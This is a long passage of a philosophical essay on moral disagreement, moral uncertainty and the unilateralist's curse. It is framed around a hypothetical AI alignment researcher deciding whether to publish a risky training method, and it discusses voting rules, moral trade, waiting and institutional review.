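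Bob's opinion is evidence for Alice only to the extent that reflection would bring their values closer. If both would end up at 6, his current rate of 10 is evidence that her rate of 1 is too low. If she would stay at 1 and he would stay at 10, his opinion is no evidence about her own values, however carefully he has thought. The best evidence might come from a colleague who once agreed with Alice and changed her mind after years of thought, because Alice's views would probably change in a similar way.

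How often reflection would lead to agreement is largely an empirical question. Slavery was once intensely controversial and now has few defenders, and Derek Parfit argued that people have practised secular moral reasoning too briefly for us to give up hope of more agreement. But the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett found that white people in the American South were more accepting of violence in response to insults than those in the North. They traced this to a culture of honour among settlers from herding societies. John Doris and other philosophers tentatively suggest that this disagreement might survive even under ideal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that any confident estimate of how much moral disagreement would survive may be premature.

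People also disagree about what counts as good reflection. If Alice spent a week reading accounts of torture and her exchange rate rose to 6, she might have corrected a failure of imagination, or the horror of what she read might have distorted her judgment. Bob would probably favour the first explanation, and a colleague with a rate of 1 would probably favour the second.

### Should a moral realist compromise?

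The existence of moral facts doesn't by itself show that Alice should give Bob's opinion any weight. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the classic argument that she should. He argued that truth is the same for all minds, so if Bob denies what Alice affirms, at least one of them is wrong. If she has no more reason to think the mistake is Bob's than her own, she can't remain certain. Someone who thinks values are attitudes would reject Sidgwick's starting point, so his argument can't persuade them.

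In 2008, Sarah McGrath used a similar principle to argue that many controversial moral beliefs, such as those about capital punishment and eating meat, are not knowledge. According to the principle, Alice doesn't know something if another person denies it and she has no more reason to think that person is wrong than that she is. The argument doesn't cover moral beliefs that nearly everyone shares, such as that pain is bad and that parents should look after their children. McGrath also thinks a very unusual opinion is a reason not to count the person who holds it as a peer, so her argument applies only where opinion is fairly evenly divided.

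Losing knowledge wouldn't settle what Alice should do. If she doesn't know that the exchange rate is below 4, Bob doesn't know that it is above 4 either, and they still have to choose. Under conciliationism, Alice should also move towards Bob's view. If she gave their exchange rates equal weight, she would adopt 5.5 and value publishing at −1.5.

Some philosophers resist this for moral questions. Wedgwood (2010) argues in *The moral evil demons* that a person's own intuitions bear on what she should believe differently from other people's beliefs, because what is rational for her to believe depends on her own mental states. Alice's sense that a flourishing future would be wonderful can guide her directly, while Bob's intuitions can affect her only through her beliefs about him. Wedgwood thinks she may rationally trust her own intuitions more, even if she has no independent evidence that Bob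 is unreliable.

This plausibly explains why Alice must start from her own intuitions. It is less clear why she should keep trusting them more than Bob's once she learns that his come from the same kind of mind and that culture or upbringing could have misled either of them. Even if Wedgwood is right, he defends only Alice's belief about suffering. Publishing requires a further defence because other people would bear the consequences.

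### Who is a moral peer?

Alice can't check anyone's record on the value of suffering the way she could check a weather forecaster's. If she counts Bob's past moral judgments as correct only when they match hers, she is using her own ethics to grade him, which is the problem Elga raised with his example of Ann and Beth.

McGrath draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. The Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?* explains her argument that we should treat anyone as a peer on moral questions because we have no independent way to identify moral experts. That seems too quick, because a lack of evidence that someone is less reliable than we are isn't evidence that they are equally reliable. King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, argues that the key premise of her sceptical argument is poorly supported and probably false. Vavova (2014),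 in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, stays closer to conciliationism but denies that it leads to an implausible moral scepticism.

There may be some neutral ground for deciding who is better placed to judge a moral question. In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, Sherman suggests that we can claim to be better placed than our opponents if almost everyone who considers the matter, including those opponents, would admit that such advantages exist, and if we can plausibly explain why the people who lack them haven't noticed the lack. Opponents of slavery such as William Wilberforce are an example. McGrath and King both accept that he could reasonably think he was better placed to judge slavery than its defenders.

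Bob could try to meet these conditions. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that people flinch from thinking about terrible suffering, tend to be optimistic, and want themselves and their families to survive. Alice would probably agree that these tendencies can bias people, and flinching would explain why she hadn't noticed the bias in herself. But the Center also says in the same essay that thinking regularly about vast suffering can lead to depression, and Alice might reply that depression makes happiness seem less valuable than it is. Each can explain the other's error, but unless one explanation fits the people involved much better, neither explanation gives Alice or Bob much reason to dismiss the other.

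They also agree that suffering is bad, that future people matter, and that extinction would harm everyone alive at the time. So each has some reason, by their own standards, to respect the other's moral judgment. This reason would be much weaker if Bob thought that suffering didn't matter or that most people deserved it.

### Taking someone else's word

Alice would rely on Bob's report of an experiment she hadn't seen, but it seems stranger for her to change her mind about the importance of suffering just because he told her to. Philosophers who object to moral deference often say that a good person understands why an action is wrong, and that accepting someone's word gives her the conclusion without the understanding. Defenders reply that if Bob is more likely to be right, ignoring him makes Alice more likely to do something wrong.

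Understanding surely matters when we judge whether Alice is wise or admirable, but it matters less to the people her decision would affect. If publishing leads to a terrible future, the victims won't benefit from her having worked out her exchange rate for herself.

Alice can also learn from Bob without deferring to him. Someone who has had an extremely painful illness can tell her what it was like. That is a fact about an experience, and learning it might change her exchange rate even if she ignores the person's opinions about ethics. Bob may also have an argument that she can assess for herself. Deference becomes an issue only when she has heard his evidence and arguments, remains unpersuaded, and has to decide whether to give his view weight anyway.

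### When you are unsure about your own ethics

Alice might not be certain of any exchange rate. Suppose she has a credence of 60% that k is 1 and 40% that it is 10. The average value of publishing is then

0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6

If she maximises this average, she should hold back, even though she thinks publishing is probably good. Publishing and holding back come out equal on this average when her credence in Bob's rate is one-third.

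But this calculation measures everything in units of happiness, which assumes that the two views agree about how good happiness is and differ about how bad suffering is. They could instead agree about how bad suffering is, and Bob's view could value happiness only a tenth as much as Alice's does. Measured in units of suffering, publishing is then worth +3 on her view and 0.4 − 1, or −0.6, on his. The average is now +1.56, and she should publish unless her credence in Bob's view is above 83%. Changing the unit has changed the decision without changing Alice's or Bob's values. Someone like Knutsson, who doubts that anything has positive value, may fit the second description better.

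The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions another approach, the moral parliament. Alice imagines a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to her credence in it. The 60% of delegates who favoured publishing would win a vote, but if the delegates could bargain, they might agree to publish only alongside work on preventing near misses. Moral uncertainty can also give people like Bob a reason to welcome some efforts to keep humanity alive, because survivors could still discover that they were wrong about ethics and change course.

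Alice may be unsure about the nature of ethics as well. Suppose her own exchange rate is 1, while all four colleagues independently arrived at 6. If there is a common truth about the rate, or if reflection would bring all five to the same answer, she takes the average, 5, as her best estimate. Publishing is then worth −1. If there is no common answer, she relies on her own values, and publishing is worth +3. Measured in units of happiness, its average value depends on her credence that there is a common answer:

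| Alice's credence in a common answer | Value of publishing |
|---|---|
| 0% | +3 |
| 25% | +2 |
| 50% | +1 |
| 75% | 0 |
| 100% | −1 |

Her colleagues' values lower her estimate even if she thinks a common answer is fairly unlikely, but in this example they change her decision only if her credence in a common answer is above 75%. The threshold is lower if her own rate is closer to the break-even rate. If her rate were 3, the threshold would be about 42%.

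Alice might also think that nothing would matter if there were no moral facts. In that case she should ignore that possibility, since her choice wouldn't matter if it were true, and decide as if she were certain that a common answer exists. People who think values are attitudes would disagree, because they think she can care about suffering even if there are no moral facts.

If the four colleagues all took their exchange rate from the same teacher, and Alice therefore counted them as one person, her average would be 3.5. Publishing would be worth +0.5, so she would still favour it even if she were certain that a common answer existed.

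## What other reasons are there to hold back, and how could a group decide?

Even if Alice has heard all her colleagues' evidence and arguments and still believes that publishing the training method would do good, she could let the group decide. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". She can do this whatever she thinks about priors, peers or the nature of ethics. But the group needs a rule for deciding, and she needs a reason to respect that rule.

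### Four rules for deciding

Bostrom and colleagues discuss four rules:

- One arbitrary member decides for everybody. In their example it is the tallest person who could carry out the project.
- Everyone follows existing laws, customs or institutions, if doing so would remove the group's bias.
- Those who could carry out the project hold a majority vote and accept the result.
- If they can't hold a vote, each of them imagines one, and acts only if she thinks a majority would be in favour.

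Choosing by height sounds absurd, but the tallest person is as likely to underestimate a project as to overestimate it. Giving her the decision therefore removes the bias that arises when the most optimistic person decides. The standard model, with five researchers and independent errors, gives these results:

| Who decides | A harmful project goes ahead (V* = −1) | The group misses a beneficial project (V* = +1) |
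|---|---|---|
| Anyone can act alone | 58% | 0.01% |
| One member chosen in advance | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Four of the five must agree | 0.3% | 18% |
| Anyone can veto | 0.01% | 58% |

Bostrom and colleagues compared the average payoffs of the first three rules. The tallest-decides rule did nearly as well as the best shared threshold, and a majority vote came close to the payoff of a group that knew the true value. The last two rows apply the same model to stricter rules.

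People who fear a dangerous technology may want to give every member a veto over its release. The most pessimistic member would then decide, as in the Security Council, so a veto makes sense only if the mistakes it prevents are much worse than the ones it causes. A milder version would let any member delay publication for a fixed time, so that one pessimist could hold up the project for a few months but not stop it.

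The imagined vote restrains someone who favours going ahead only if she knows something about her colleagues' opinions beyond what she can infer from her own. In the earlier threshold example, suppose Alice knows only her own measurement of the project's value, which is +1. She should expect each colleague to have a 66% chance of a favourable measurement too, so she will imagine a vote in favour, as will anyone else whose own measurement is favourable. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point when they say that the rule works if optimists realise they are unusually optimistic.

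### What can a vote do when priors or values differ?

A majority vote is accurate in the model because errors scatter around the truth and tend to cancel out. Differences in priors may not cancel out in this way. Suppose the five researchers have credences of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 in threat model A, and each favours publishing only if their credence is above two-thirds. They will vote against publishing by four to one. If four more people from Alice's research group then joined, all with a credence of 0.8, the vote would be five to four in favour, although nobody had learned anything new about A. Shared errors would limit what the vote could correct, as they did with schools of thought.

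Voting still does some good here. It shifts the decision from the person with the most extreme prior, who decides when anyone can act alone, to the person in the middle, so Alice can't impose an unusual prior on everybody else. This helps even if the whole community leans the wrong way, though voting won't correct that lean.

When researchers differ only in their values, there is no error for a vote to remove. In the earlier example, four researchers opposed publication because they gave more weight to deaths a century from now, and the fifth favoured it. A four-to-one vote against publishing would accurately reflect what they wanted. It would also give each of them an equal say, which is a reason for the fifth to accept the result even if she learns nothing from it. Choosing one member by lot to decide would be fair only in a weaker sense. Each would have an equal chance of being chosen,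 but there would be a one-in-five chance that the method was published against the wishes of the other four.

Giving everyone an equal vote also has a drawback, because it ignores how much each person cares. Weitzman's unequal voting thresholds address one part of this by allowing for a difference between the harm of doing too much and the harm of doing too little. If the same four people outvote the fifth on every question, she may also reasonably ask what she gains by accepting the results.

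### Fairness and reciprocity

Even if Alice's credence of 0.8 is exactly right, and publishing is therefore a good bet, there is still a 20% chance that it will do serious harm to people who had no say in it. That gives her a reason to involve others in the decision. It isn't always a reason to do nothing, because if the method would save lives, the people who would die without it also had no say.

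Reciprocity gives Alice a reason to hold back that is based on her own estimates. Suppose each of the five researchers values her own favourite project at +4 and each of the others' at −8. If they all go ahead, each expects a total of 4 − 32 = −28. If they all hold back, each expects 0. Alice can therefore prefer an agreement to hold back without conceding that she is wrong about any of the projects. The agreement would still be worthwhile if she valued the others' projects at only −2 each, since she would give up 4 to avoid losing 8.

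This works only if the others hold back too. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to accept the result of a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that letting the fifth country influence the others without making the same sacrifice would be unfair, and that excluding it from the vote might encourage countries to cooperate. Researchers face a further difficulty because a dangerous method may come up only once. If Bob publishes it, Alice can't restore the balance by breaking her side of the agreement.

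### Trading instead of fighting

People with different values can sometimes do better by making a deal than by acting alone or voting. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two colleagues who each plan to donate $1,000, one to a charity that campaigns for gun control and the other to a charity that campaigns against it. Their donations would largely cancel out. They both think the poverty charity Oxfam does good work, so they agree to give it the $2,000 instead. Both think this is a better outcome, although neither has changed their mind about gun control.

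The deal can work even if they disagree about some facts. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Then each thinks the two opposed donations have the same net effect as giving $500 to their own side. They should still prefer giving $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

Alignment researchers could make the same kind of deal. If Alice was going to spend 100 hours campaigning for open publication and Bob 100 hours campaigning against it, they could instead spend the 200 hours on a safety test they both value. Without a deal, they might keep undoing each other's work. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse persists in a milder form when people can reverse a project, because reversing it wastes resources and the two sides may waste more by continuing to work against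 each other. In the geoengineering experiment, the students who could cancel one another's production lost most of their possible earnings this way.

Publication is harder to divide, but offering something in return can help. Suppose Alice values publishing at +4 and Bob values it at −8. Bob offers to spend two months on an experiment for Alice, which she values at +6 and he values doing at −3. If she accepts and holds back, she gets 6 instead of 4, and he loses 3 instead of 8. Ord also suggests lotteries for cases where two people could work together on only one of their projects and each would rather work alone than join the other's. Tossing a coin to choose the shared project may give both of them a better prospect than working separately.

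Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Bob must trust that Alice will keep the method secret long after he has finished the experiment. He must also trust that she would have published it without the deal, which she may not know herself. Offers like his could also encourage threats. Ord gives the example of a man who starts eating meat hoping to be paid to stop, but thinks people would stop making such offers if they did more harm than good. That answer is less reassuring for a dangerous method, since a researcher who developed it to bargain could still publish it after the offers stopped.

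A trade can also be expected to improve things only by the standards of the people who make it. If Alice and Bob agreed to publish the method in return for some favour to Bob, the other three researchers and everybody else would still bear the risk. Ord expects the benefits to outsiders to outweigh the harms if people with all sorts of views take part, but that gives little assurance about a single deal between two people.

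### The value of waiting

Alice can have a reason to wait even if nobody disagrees with her. With a credence of 0.8 in threat model A, she expects publishing now to be worth +4. Suppose she could first run an experiment with a 75% chance of pointing to the right threat model. If the result favoured A, she would publish, and if it went against A, her credence would fall to 57% and she would hold back. Her expected value is then

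0.8 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.25 × 20 = 5

She gains 1 by waiting, so the experiment is worth running if she loses less than that from the delay. She gains by waiting only because she can't publish the method now and undo all the effects if the experiment gives a bad result.

The result also has to be able to change Alice's decision. If her credence in A were above 86%, a single unfavourable result would leave it above two-thirds, and she would publish anyway. The experiment is worth more to someone with a credence of 60% than to Alice, because that person would hold back now and get 0, but expects +2.5 from running the experiment and publishing if it favours A. So a supporter and an opponent of publication can both prefer to wait, even if they expect different results. Waiting is less attractive if the method is urgently needed, or if another laboratory will probably publish it in the meantime.

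A decision to reveal information can be impossible to reverse, unlike a decision to withhold it, as the case of the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat shows. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium might start a chain reaction and cause an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which Bostrom and his coauthors say triggered Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, because he had come to think that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

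### When everyone agrees for opposite reasons

Even if Alice and Bob both want to publish, their reasons may be incompatible, so their agreement may not settle whether they should. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives the example of a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some people want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they expect only a little extra trade, which will make life more convenient and leave their valued traditions alone. These expectations can't both be right, so at least one group will be disappointed.

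Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, and thinks it gives an outsider no reason to support or oppose the bridge. The two groups' reasons conflict, so their agreement doesn't show which of them is right about the consequences or about what is worth having.

The same thing can happen with a training method. Suppose the method will mostly help a few large laboratories if forecast A is right, and many small ones if forecast B is right. Alice thinks large laboratories are easier to supervise, so she counts the first outcome as a gain of 10 and the second as a loss of 20. Bob distrusts concentrated power, so he reverses those values. Alice's credence in A is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1, so each is confident of getting the outcome they want and values publication at 9 − 2 = +7. At their average credence of 0.5, each would value it at 5 − 10 = −5.

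| Credence in A | Value to Alice | Value to Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −17 | +7 | −10 |
| 0.3 | −11 | +1 | −10 |
| 0.5 | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| 0.7 | +1 | −11 | −10 |
| 0.9 | +7 | −17 | −10 |

One of them will gain 10 and the other will lose 20, so the total is −10 whatever the credence. They would vote unanimously for something that is certain to do them more harm than good in total.

The economists Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, propose a test for such cases and introduce it with a bet about a pillow. One man is 90% confident that it contains natural down, and the other is 90% confident that it doesn't. The loser pays the winner $100, but they have to cut the pillow open to find out who won, and the winner must replace it for $50. Each expects to make $35, but together they are certain to lose $50, because the $100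 only moves from one to the other.

In the simplest version of the test, an observer calculates the combined value of a choice under every weighted average of the parties' beliefs. If the choice is worse than the alternative under all of them, the observer can call it bad without knowing whose beliefs are right. If it is better under all of them, it is good. Otherwise the test is inconclusive. In the example, publication fails because its combined value is negative at every credence between 0.1 and 0.9. It would still fail if the observer gave one researcher's gains and losses twice the weight of the other's, but not if the observer gave them three times the weight.

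This test is demanding, and it can't settle the usual dispute about threat models. When Alice and Bob agreed about the stakes and differed only in their credences in threat model A, publication was good on her belief and bad on his, so the test gives no verdict. In such cases, Brunnermeier and colleagues advise a government not to intervene in a market. That default suits alignment research less well, because Alice can publish if nobody intervenes.

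Brunnermeier and colleagues also assume that the observer knows some beliefs are distorted, for instance by overconfidence, and they set aside disagreements from different priors. They acknowledge that the test is paternalistic, since it can overrule a choice everybody involved wants. Alice and Bob could object that neither of their priors is distorted, but their credences in the same forecast can't both be accurate, and the combined loss is the same whichever of them is nearer the truth.

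*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) offers a milder test. It notes that trade based on different tastes seems harmless because tastes can't be wrong, whereas trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that somebody is mistaken. On this test, unanimity counts in favour of a choice only if there is a single belief that would lead everybody to make that choice if they all held it. A computer scientist who is 90% confident in her new company and an investor who is only 30% confident can pass, because the deal would suit both of them at either credence. Alice and Bob can't pass, because she favours publication only if A is more than two-thirds likely and he favours it only if A is less than one-third likely. Failing the test removes the support that their agreement seemed to give to publication, but it doesn't show that holding back would be better. The test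 over averaged beliefs does show that in this case.

Unanimity can mislead even when people share both priors and values. In another of Mongin's examples, an urn contains mostly black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. They then say whether the number of white balls drawn was odd or even. If both draw white, each will assume the other probably drew black, and both will say "odd". An observer who knows how they reason can infer that both drew white, so the correct answer is "even". Similarly, two researchers might each find one warning sign that would be harmless alone, and both vote to publish because neither knows what the other found. Sharing their evidence before voting would correct the mistake.

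### Who should have a vote?

The people who could publish a method may not be a fair sample of informed opinion. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people cannot carry out a project only because they thought it was a bad idea and stopped working towards it. Suppose ten research groups considered developing the training method. Five decided that it would be dangerous and did something else. Of the five that went ahead, four now want to publish. Those five would vote four to one to publish, but all ten would vote six to four against. If a project looks good on only one threat model, the people able to do it will often be those who already believed in that threat model.

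One could instead give a vote to everyone competent to judge the project, or to everyone it would affect. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a project that any of three people could carry out. Two of the three favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. It seems wrong to let the two decide just because they are a majority of the three. But someone has to decide who counts as competent, and if researchers disagree about threat models, each side may think the other lacks the necessary judgement.

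Secrecy makes a wider vote harder, because Alice can't explain the method to the voters without revealing it. In an endnote to their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the people who know a secret could imagine that others knew it too, and ask how those others would vote on releasing it into the actual world, where most people don't know it. But a few insiders would then have to guess what outsiders would think, which is hard if their values differ. A group could also tell outsiders about the likely effects without revealing how the method works. The outsiders might not be able to check the forecasts, but they could say how much risk they would accept for a given benefit.

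The choice of voters matters most when the people who know a secret have reason to keep it. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that if Daniel Ellsberg had imagined a vote among the people with access to the Pentagon Papers, the majority would presumably have opposed leaking them. If he had included the American public, the majority might well have supported him. Likewise, if five employees of an AI company know that its model has failed a safety test, a majority of the five shouldn't get to decide whether the people at risk find out.

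The 2013 working paper raises a related objection, that conformity makes powerful groups better at coordinating. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a criminal cartel that any one boss could destroy by withdrawing. The public may be better off if the bosses act independently and the cartel falls apart. Similarly, a rule that helps five safety researchers avoid a reckless publication could also help five executives keep a dangerous project secret.

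### Hasn't acting alone mostly turned out well?

Ellsberg is one of many people whom we now admire for defying the majority. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis urged doctors to wash their hands when most of them saw no need, and Harriet Tubman broke the law to help people escape from slavery. Defenders of unilateral action conclude that the curse has been mostly good, and that a general rule of conformity would only add to the pressures that already discourage new ideas. Bostrom and colleagues concede in the working paper that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they call "embarrassing for our argumentation".

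One of their replies is that we may remember successes better than failures. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two wild rabbits from England, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many others could have imported them before him. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. There may be many such cases that nobody remembers, and if a unilateral act had killed everyone, nobody would be left to remember it.

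Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that acting alone may have helped because people used to be too obedient. The tendency to act alone would then have partly offset the tendency to obey, and correcting only one of them could have made things worse. They think this is less true of science today, because scientists win prizes for being original and publishing first. Whether it is true of alignment researchers depends on their incentives, since one might gain a reputation by publishing while another might lose her job by criticising her employer.

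Their third reply is that humanity may have been lucky. It would be surprising if thousands of independent bad bets paid off, but innovators may in effect have made one large bet that science and technology would be beneficial. If so, their successes are not thousands of separate pieces of evidence and don't show that the next technology will be safe. This is possible, but it is a weak reply by itself, since one could use it to dismiss almost any run of successes.

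The famous cases also differ from Alice's, and the differences matter more than the number of cases. Tubman and the slaveholders did not share an aim, and neither did Galileo and the Church. Doctors who tried washing their hands could stop if it didn't work. We can therefore learn little from these cases about whether to publish when publication can't be undone and colleagues who want the same outcome think it would be a disaster.

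### Institutions that catch mistakes

Armstrong accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks existing institutions already deal with much of the problem. Suppose a researcher uses a computer to find a molecule that might treat malaria, but the program also predicts possible side effects. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on for further testing. Drug development has many later stages for finding side effects, so a mistake here will probably do little harm. Markets similarly benefit from entrepreneurs who try things most people expect to fail, because the failures mainly cost the entrepreneurs and their investors.

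The protection depends on somebody being able to stop the project later. Armstrong contrasts drugs with leaded petrol in the 1920s, when governments had no effective way to catch and regulate pollution. He thinks people should take the curse most seriously for rare but extreme risks, weakly regulated activities and new technologies. In 2016 he wrote that future AI, though not the AI of that time, belonged to all three categories. His argument therefore gives Alice a reason to ask who could still correct her mistake. If she gives the method to a few laboratories for testing, they could find a problem and stop, but nobody could stop its use after she posted it online.

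Biologists have created institutions of this kind for risky research. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where the participants broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Scientists could support the pause without accepting that the experiments were too dangerous.

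In a later example, two studies from the early 2000s, one on a modified mousepox virus and one on making poliovirus artificially, made some people fear they would help somebody develop biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to look for papers that were especially prone to misuse and to seek outside advice about publishing them. The agreement had no legal force, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may have helped to lift the curse. They say the procedure was used again after two studies showed how to make avian influenza spread through the air between ferrets.

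Alignment researchers who wanted a similar review would have to choose the reviewers carefully. Like the virologists' reviewers, people who share a threat model could miss the mistakes that follow from it. A panel that included people with both threat models would be more likely to notice them but also more likely to disagree, so it would need to settle in advance whether a majority could approve a paper or one member could delay it. It would also need the cooperation of the people who already had the method, because Alice could put her paper on her own website even if a journal refused it.
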